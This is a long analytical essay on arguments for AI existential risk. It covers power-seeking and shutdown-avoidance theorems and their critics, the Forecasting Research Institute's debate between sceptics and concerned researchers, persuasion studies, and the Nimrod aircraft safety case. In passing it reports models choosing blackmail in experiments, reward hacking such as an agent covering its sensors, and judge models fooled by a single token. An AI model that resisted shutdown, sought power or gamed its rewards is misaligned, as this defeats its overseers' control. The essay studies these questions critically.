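Turner and colleagues prove something more general, because they don't need to assume that the rewards are random. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them. If each assignment had one vote, the room would beat shutdown by 18 to 6, whatever the four numbers were. The proof rests on a swap:

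1. Take any assignment in which shutdown has the highest reward.
2. Swap the rewards for shutdown and A.
3. A now has the highest reward, so entering the room is best.
4. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour the room as favour shutdown.
5. The assignments in which B or C has the highest reward also favour the room, so it wins outright.

The general theorem about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent that dies immediately can reach only the "game over" state, while one that stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real score.

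To connect this with power, the researchers define the power of a state *s* as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent waits. E averages over the possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step.

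An agent in the room can go to the best of the three end states and collect that state's reward at every later step. Its power is therefore the expected value of the highest of three rewards, which is 3/4 if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down has only one reward available, so its power is 1/2.

Optimal policies don't always seek power under the definition. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one route leads to a junction from which the agent can reach three end states, and another leads directly to two of the three. The junction has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is optimal only a third of the time, because the direct route is quicker whenever one of its two end states is best.

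In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner had already reported a related problem. One link he had claimed between the two was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. He softened his language but still thought there was a good chance that "the theorem we're looking for" existed. Like Leibniz, he knew what he hoped to prove, but he told readers when a result fell short, and the published paper includes a case in which seeking power is usually a mistake. Writing the argument as mathematics evidently led him to claim less, although there is no sign that it changed his beliefs.

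### From the theorem to a forecast

To get from the theorem to a prediction that AI systems will disempower humanity, someone would have to argue roughly like this:

1. In many environments, the optimal policies for most reward functions avoid shutdown and keep options open.
2. Trained AI systems will behave enough like optimal policies.
3. Their goals will be like a random pick from all the possible reward functions.
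4. To keep their options open, they will take power from people.
5. They will take enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Turner and colleagues prove only a version of step 1. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and warn that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

Step 2 is doubtful because an optimal policy may require knowledge that nobody has. As they point out, some policy would have you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and his colleague Prasad Tadepalli, partly solves this problem by extending the result to agents that don't choose optimally but whose choices can be redirected by changing their goals. The example with three doors shows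 why this is possible. Suppose the agent makes mistakes and goes to its second-favourite end state half the time. Each state is the favourite in six of the 24 assignments and the second favourite in another six, so the agent still shuts down only a quarter of the time.

However, the theorems apply to an agent that makes mistakes only if it is still pursuing the rewards. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". In an essay from the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that trained systems would not do this by default, because rewards reinforce whatever computations led to them, and this need not produce a system that pursues reward. A child who gets sweets for practising the piano may end up loving music. Thorstad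 (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, similarly distinguishes what developers reward a system for from what it learns to pursue.

A defender can apply the theorem to whatever goals the system does learn, but then the prediction depends on which goals those are.

### Are an AI system's goals like a random pick?

Every reward function counts equally in the comparison between the room and shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice, since developers usually try to specify good ones. If developers made shutdown the most rewarding option in 95% of the systems they built, 95% of those systems would shut down. The theorem would still be true, because it is about how many reward functions favour each option, regardless of how likely a real system is to have any of them.

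Thorstad uses his own values to illustrate the problem. He rates helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to reassign these numbers, 18 make a crime the best option, which is 75%, as in the shutdown example. But nobody would conclude that he has a 75% chance of committing a crime, because his upbringing made some values much more likely than others. He thinks that even imperfect moral learning would similarly be enough for a superintelligent system to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

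Believers in AI risk can reply that training may be far less reliable than a human upbringing. Thorstad himself describes an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its developers wanted it to open chests. He answers that these systems were very simple and that language models understand what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about behaviour, given how often models chose blackmail in Anthropic's experiments. But the tomatoes, the refusal and the blackmail are all evidence about what training produces, which step 3 requires. A theorem about all possible rewards can't provide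 that evidence, and Erhardt's numbered argument for AI doom lacked it too.

The vote also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland had 97 states and the room still led to three, the best state would be in Dreamland in 97% of the assignments. Someone who trusts the vote must accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, which would give developers an easy way to make them safe. They could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. But then the number of states doesn't settle how the agent will behave, either here or in the shutdown example.

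The best defense of the theorem I can think of is that, in the real world, nobody has to invent the extra states.

 

Turner's dissertation plausibly argues that an AI system that gains power can bring about far more outcomes than one that has been switched off, but the system must also prefer some of those outcomes to others.

### Options, power and people

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument. He proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, an AI system with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. The three doors show how this result fits with the power-seeking theorem. If the agent entered the room and then went through a door at random, it would prefer the room half the time, assuming that high and low rewards are equally likely. The probability rises from 50% to 75% entirely because the agent can choose the door.

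Gallow therefore agrees that random desires create some bias towards having more choices later. He also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's current desires, but none towards survival, resources or technology as such. A system that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

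Having more choices is also different from having power over people. Thorstad notes that an agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity also seeks power in the theorem's sense, since it wants to be in a good position to do so. Gallow adds that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but becoming one would take too much of his time, so he isn't trying to.

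Thorstad separates three easily confused claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Steps 4 and 5 require the third. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek power, as they define it, tend to disempower others. Gallow has argued that taking over might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer other agents to interact with.

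An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals more directly with resources. As Thorstad describes it, a superintelligent agent allocates resources among the regions of a universe. If it doesn't care what happens in one region, it will drain that region whenever it can use the resources better elsewhere. That would be terrible for people living there, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that the agent doesn't care about them, which is what critics of AI risk arguments dispute.

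### What the theorem does establish

Turner and colleagues were partly responding to people who thought fears of power-seeking AI came from imagining machines as human. They have a good answer to the simplest version of this view, because the agent in the example avoids shutdown without any survival instinct. A developer who wants a system to accept being switched off can't rely on leaving self-preservation out of its goals.

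*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a more general defence. Tarsney replaces the states and rewards with decision trees, and assumes only that an agent maximises the expected value of the final outcome, whatever it values. He finds that if the agent's goals are random, power is useful to it in several precise senses. But we often can't rank the agent's options by how much power they give it. For instance, whether a large laboratory gives a system more power than a large sum of money may depend on its goals.

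The prediction is stronger for an agent that has a good chance of absolute power. Whatever its goal, an agent that could bring about any outcome without drawbacks would do at least as well by taking that power as by choosing any other option. This matters to people who believe in AI risk because these are the systems they worry about most. The point is less decisive if taking power has drawbacks, or if the agent cares about what it does to people along the way. Tarsney says he is defending one premise and is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, partly because it is unclear whether giving AI systems the right goals will be hard.

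Thorstad's 2026 paper focuses on the Turner model, so it doesn't settle whether Tarsney's version succeeds. But his objection about the old lady applies to both, because both treat every reassignment of values equally. The critics also differ over goal preservation. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (accepted by *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, whereas Gallow found a bias towards preserving them.

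The mathematics has narrowed the dispute. Tarsney and Thorstad can both accept the theorem and still disagree about its relevance to real systems. They now need evidence about the goals that training produces, which another theorem about random goals would not provide.

### Are solvable models too simple?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) raise a broader doubt about whether people can learn anything about extinction from mathematical models. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Without taking a position on whether it is true, they ask what a model would need to contain to test one common argument for it.

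They explain their approach with an example about a rocket. Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because she has pointed it at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. Even an elegant model can't test Bob's argument if its Moon is stationary, but a model with a moving Moon might, even if it gets much of the physics wrong.

For the argument about extinction, they conclude that a model must meet at least these conditions:

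- The things people care about, such as happiness, can't be basic labels like "help" and "harm", because part of the argument is that people can't specify them precisely.
- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The agent must have some way around restrictions, such as manipulating others or copying itself.

A rigorous proof also requires experts to work out the agent's best strategies. The real world meets all the listed conditions but is far too complicated to solve. Simple Markov decision processes can be solved, but the example with three doors has no people to manipulate and nothing to dismantle. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model meeting all the conditions would be too complex to analyse. Experiments might require building increasingly powerful AI, which is dangerous if the hypothesis is true. The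 researchers therefore suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk.

They present this as a possibility and haven't proved that every suitable model would be unmanageable. They also allow that researchers might divide the question into smaller problems and study each with a simpler model. The Turner theorem makes most sense as an answer to one such problem, namely whether an agent needs a survival instinct to avoid shutdown. The same standard applies to sceptics, who can't show that people are safe by building a toy model in which the AI happens to be harmless.

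### Does mathematics sway readers?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* uses "optimal", "tend" and "power" in technical senses, so a reader who can't follow the mathematics may think the paper proves that advanced AI will try to take over. Nietzsche thought Spinoza wrote his philosophy as geometric proofs to frighten off attackers. A theorem could discourage criticism in the same way, even if nobody intended it to.

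Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics into social science, suspected that people in his new field were too much in awe of mathematics. In the experiment in which he added an irrelevant equation to one of two abstracts, the 200 participants came from an online labour market and received 50 cents each. The added sentence announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects", which neither abstract had mentioned. The table gives the average advantage of the abstract with the equation, in points on a scale of 0 to 100:

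| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| **All** | **200** | **4.7** |

Eriksson found no clear effect in medicine either, but that group had only 16 people, so the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about −6 to 12 points. The estimate for mathematics, science and technology is more precise, though an advantage of about three points is still possible.

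Experience of reading research didn't seem to help. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100, so well-read people in AI policy may not be immune. But participants spent only about five minutes on a task with no consequences.

Evidence that technical decoration changes what people believe is shakier. In *Blinded with Science* (2016), Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that adding a trivial graph or a chemical formula to a description of a drug made people more likely to believe that it worked. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen reported four replications of the graph experiment, with 623 participants in total. Text with a graph was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so, though the graph may have slightly improved people's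 understanding of the information. Dragicevic and Jansen did not retest the chemical formula, which is closer than a graph to an equation in an argument about AI.

Language models now grade many answers that no person reads, and text that only looks like reasoning can fool them too. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that models checking answers against a correct solution often accepted responses that contained only an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Those responses contained no argument, so the result doesn't show whether models score a real argument higher when it is presented formally. To test that, researchers could give models the same flawed case for or against AI doom as ordinary prose, as numbered premises, and with an irrelevant equation added, then compare how often they identify the flaw.

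## A structured debate between AI risk sceptics and the concerned

Numbered premises and theorems can show two people where they disagree, but may not reduce the disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to work out what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

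Half the participants were sceptics. Nine of them were superforecasters, who are skilled generalist forecasters, and two were specialists. All 11 had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier FRI tournament. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of these concerned participants.

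FRI defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's, which includes a permanent loss of power to AI systems. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project partly because they came to expect a takeover that people would survive.

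### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics began by reading recommended material on AI risk. Both groups then argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when a discussion became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

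The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate may explain little of even this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how politicians and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without debating.

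Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. A concerned participant (alias Yael) summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and the concerned case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". Each side thinks the other's outcome requires too many things to happen together. Soares and Carlsmith had the same dispute about multiplying probabilities. However, listing arguments is a fairly easy test of understanding, and some participants still felt that the other group had misunderstood them.

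### How to score a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. A good crux needs a reasonable chance of happening as well as a large effect on people's beliefs. For example, the median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the question scored poorly because the sceptics gave this only about a 0.25% chance.

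The strongest crux for bringing the groups together was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Will METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off? Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with Yael and a sceptic called Blake:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
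| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The expected gap once they know the answer comes from two steps:

1. Combine 15% and 31.5% into a single probability. The researchers average the odds using a geometric mean, which gives about 22.2%.
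2. Weight the two possible gaps by that probability: 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

So Blake and Yael should expect the answer to bring them about one point closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues report a final gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and seem to have converted the percentage back into points, which would explain the difference.

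The calculation also depends on whose forecast of METR's findings is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because coherent forecasters can't expect new evidence to lower their own probability on average. If Blake's 15% is right, the gap falls to about 20.9. The gap is therefore expected to narrow only if we give some weight to Blake's view that these abilities are unlikely to appear. If they do appear, Blake and Yael will be further apart in percentage points than they are now.

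Six of the other questions had no effect on the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030. Each participant's own best crux gave them a median of only 5% (concerned) or 10% (sceptics) of the information they would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. But FRI did not ask how people would respond to several surprising answers at once, so the cruxes might explain more together.

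FRI published the forecasts and code in a package called *adversarial-collab*, so critics can check the scores or try a different formula. The debate's structure was more useful for allowing these checks than for changing the participants' minds.

### Why did so few minds change?

One explanation is that none of the main cruxes was due to be settled during the eight weeks, so participants had identified evidence that would change their minds but hadn't yet seen it. The sceptics' low starting estimates also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that alone would bring their current probability above 0.1%.

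But timing can't be the whole explanation, because most of the gap remained when participants imagined learning the answers. Events before 2030 may reveal little about 2100, or the participants may have treated some informative events as irrelevant. In FRI's earlier tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems had already reached that standard when Kestin and Soares (2026) wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Yet in 2023 the median sceptic said that even AI solving novel mathematical problems would raise their probability of catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

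Different starting assumptions explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a 50% fall in population or very low well-being, the median probabilities were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

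The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. If experts agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, but the sceptics' wouldn't change. This seriously limits what formal presentation can do, because numbering an argument's steps gives people who distrust long chains of reasoning about the future no reason to trust it more.

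Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible cause and cite Kunda, but they did not measure it. The most suggestive evidence is that each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about five AI alignment researchers, and the sceptics' question was about superforecasters. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it would make no difference to them if at least three of the five halved their estimates.

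That could be loyalty to a group or a sensible decision to trust people whose judgment seems good. The researchers think the second is more likely. I think different starting assumptions best explain the small movement, although wishes may have influenced which assumptions people found natural.

A peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

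### Premises that nobody stated

FRI needed its participants to cooperate for two months, whereas *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to reconstruct arguments that guests had already made in public on the Lex Fridman podcast. It covered 493 episodes from 2018 to March 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's remarks on AI into premises and conclusions, and a third combined their answers. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgment. The researchers then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the others were resolved.

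For existential risk, the results were:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how AI will develop and what it will cause, and much less about present facts or what would be desirable. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun argued that countermeasures always follow technological breakthroughs, and Yampolskiy replied in effect that there is no second chance after an extinction.

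Reconstructing an argument can hide gaps that a critic would want to find. For 76% of the conclusions, the models supplied at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. They filled the gaps as if each speaker meant to give a coherent argument. One premise added to Yampolskiy's argument, which he would presumably accept, was that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. But if a guest says that AI will accept being switched off because it has no survival instinct, a model might add the premise that only systems with a survival instinct resist shutdown. The guest may believe this, or may never have considered it.

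Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments. They found no invented content, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. This is reassuring about the models' accuracy, but a premise can look reasonable to a reviewer without being what the speaker meant, and the method gives speakers no chance to correct it. The problem is worst for value judgments, 42.5% of which were implicit, so the finding that values matter little depends partly on premises the models supplied.

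The choice of categories matters too. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* classified premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral, with no separate category for forecasts.

Koçak and colleagues say the FRI study independently supports their conclusion that the dispute is not mainly about values. That support is weak because FRI chose people for their different probabilities and then asked them for more probabilities, which gave a disagreement about values little chance to appear. However, one sceptic's comment does fit the conclusion. They thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

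### Which arguments persuade people?

In 2024, the research group AI Impacts tested a range of arguments on about 570 Americans in four small polls. Grace and Young (2024) had set the arguments out as premises and conclusions in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One goes roughly like this:

1. Some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if people developed them.
2. AI will greatly speed up the development of harmful technologies.
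3. AI will give many more people access to them.
4. Therefore, AI development poses an existential risk.

The argument needs the further premise that AI won't speed up defences by just as much, but it was still among the most effective at raising people's estimates of the danger.

Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or severely disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 20% raised their answer, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an average increase of about 1.3%. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their probability and 7 raised it.

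As a control, AI Impacts also included an "argument" for existential risk that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was the third worst at raising people's probabilities, but people rated it the third most compelling. They may have been rating whether they agreed with the text rather than whether it supported the conclusion. If so, we can learn little from such ratings about whether readers checked an argument's logic. AI Impacts warns that it did not analyse the data carefully.

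None of these polls compared numbered arguments with the same arguments in ordinary prose. A search found no experiment that did, although one may exist. Such an experiment could usefully include the music argument. If numbering helps readers reason, it should make them more likely to reject that argument, and if it only adds authority, they should rate the argument more highly.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 respondents, in which existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people and risks to jobs and children were the most effective. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares gave a short talk and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.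 Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, whereas two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

The average shift was larger than in the AI Impacts polls, but this doesn't show that talks persuade better than lists. The audience had chosen to attend an event about Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the study had no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote it. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even though the survey was anonymous.

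*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn them. Weeks of study barely changed the views of FRI's sceptics, which is a reason to doubt that familiarity is enough to make people concerned.

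## The Nimrod safety case

The participants in FRI's debate didn't have to reach agreement. In aviation, railways and nuclear power, somebody has to decide whether a machine may operate, and the people responsible for it often have to present a safety case, an argument that it is safe to operate. AI companies have started writing safety cases for their models. The best-known flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft.

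### From Piper Alpha to safety cases

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and the fires that followed destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and his recommendations led to regulations in 1992 that required safety cases for offshore installations. Britain's nuclear licensing regime had already required safety cases since 1965, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*.

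Regulators had traditionally written detailed rules for each industry, usually in response to accidents. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) points out that dangerous industries already had safety standards before the big accidents, but these were often prescriptive codes. An operator who follows every rule can still miss a danger that no rule covers. Cullen wanted operators to demonstrate to themselves that their activities were safe, and to keep discussing this with the regulator instead of treating the safety case as "a one-off exercise".

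### How to build one

The structure of a safety case owes a lot to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who thought formal deduction was a poor model for most practical arguments. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he distinguished a claim, the grounds for it, and the warrant, the general rule that justifies moving from the grounds to the claim. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its toasters won't catch fire when bread gets stuck. The grounds are that the toasters switched themselves off in every test. The warrant is that toasters in people's kitchens will behave like the ones in the tests.

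This argument isn't valid in the logician's sense, because a toaster could pass every test and still catch fire. British defence guidance asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case", but "valid" must mean something looser there. Toulmin also allowed for rebuttals, which are circumstances in which the warrant fails, as it might if crumbs clogged the timer.

By the 1990s, safety cases had become a problem in themselves. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, describe them as growing in size, complexity and cost. Kelly and his colleagues at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to make the argument visible. In a GSN diagram, rectangles contain goals, which are the claims to establish. Parallelograms contain strategies for breaking a goal into smaller ones, and circles contain evidence. A small diagram for the toaster might look like this:

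- Goal 1: The toaster is acceptably safe for making toast in a home kitchen.
  - Strategy: Show that each hazard the engineers identified is under control.
    - Goal 2: Stuck bread will not start a fire.
      - Evidence: In 500 tests with stuck bread, the timer cut the power every time.
    - Goal 3: The toaster will not give its user an electric shock.
      - Evidence: Engineers found no current on the outside of 50 sample toasters.

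The weakest point is the strategy, because it assumes that the engineers identified every hazard. If they forgot that people poke forks into toasters, Goal 1 could be false even with excellent evidence under Goals 2 and 3.

The evidence for Goal 2 is also weaker than it looks. A timer that failed in 0.6% of cases would still pass 500 tests in a row about 5% of the time (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a country where bread gets stuck a million times a year, that rate would mean 6,000 failures a year. The diagram doesn't include this calculation, but it shows a critic which test to ask about.

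### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

A duct carrying very hot air ran through a bay near the fuel tanks. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during the refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage, and entered the bay through joints or seals. The duct and the valve were both working as designed, so an engineer who looked only for parts that might break could have missed the danger.

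The danger built up over two decades. The manufacturer installed the first hot duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979, and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when work on one for the Nimrod was already under way. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's executive summary, calls the Nimrod safety case the best opportunity to catch these design flaws.

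### How 40% of the hazards stayed open

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence (MOD) project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

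BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that it had not finished dealing with them, and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, the company offered only a vague recommendation for further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team then had to rate the outstanding risks itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable".

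The Military Aviation Authority lists errors in what the safety case contained about the fire risk:

| What the authors claimed | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The bay had a system to detect and put out fires | It had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| The hot ducts had insulation, which made their surfaces cooler | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
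| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | There were about 30 leaks from couplings in 1988, and by 2006 about one a fortnight in operational aircraft |

If the rate in the last claim was for a whole aircraft, a fleet that flew 10,000 hours a year would have had one leak a century.

An engineer who gave each of these four claims a 90% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four were wrong at one in 10,000 (0.1⁴). All four were wrong, and they probably were not independent, because asking the people who flew and repaired the aircraft would have exposed most of the mistakes. Those people, at RAF Kinloss in Scotland, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

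Finding these errors required no training in logic. A mechanic with a torch could have disproved the first claim. Separating the claims made them easy to check, but this didn't help because nobody with the right knowledge had the job of checking them.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought the safety case process was "fatally undermined" by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed.

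Thirty years of flying is real evidence, but the aircraft had changed over that time. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old, the RAF had been using the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were ageing. The record also included other lost Nimrods, one of which its crew had ditched in the sea after a fire they could not put out. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

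This was confirmation bias, but it isn't clear how much of it was motivated. Someone can sincerely expect an old aircraft to be safe without particularly wanting it to be. Still, many people had reasons to want that conclusion. The review's chapter on the MOD, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes a target to cut the logistics organisation's costs by 20% in five years. A former senior RAF officer told the review that officers had once needed to keep on top of airworthiness, but that by 2004 promotion depended on controlling costs. The MOD also needed the Nimrods for operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and their replacement was late, so finding a fatal hazard would have been very inconvenient as well as expensive.

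Haddon-Cave puts more weight on distraction than on wishful thinking. He says the project team's leaders were so preoccupied with cuts and reorganisation that they gave the safety case too little attention. Either could explain why the report went unread, and both may be true. The handover meetings were different, because a company that knowingly leaves out open hazards is misleading its customer, not reasoning badly.

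The Nimrod safety case was written with its expected conclusion already known, as was Leibniz's attempt to prove who should be king of Poland. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases in general tended to reach the conclusion the customer or designer wanted.

### Does asking for proof of safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at MIT, thinks the task itself causes the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people look for evidence that supports the goal they have been given. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will collect signs of safety and interpret doubtful evidence generously. She proposes that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe by looking for ways it could cause harm, early enough to influence the design.

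An engineer who has to show that the Nimrod's bay is safe can list insulation, rare leaks and a fire suppression system. One who has to explain how the bay could burn would look for fuel and something hot enough to ignite it, and would find both. But an engineer who was sure the aircraft was safe could still make only a short search and report that there was no way for a fire to start.

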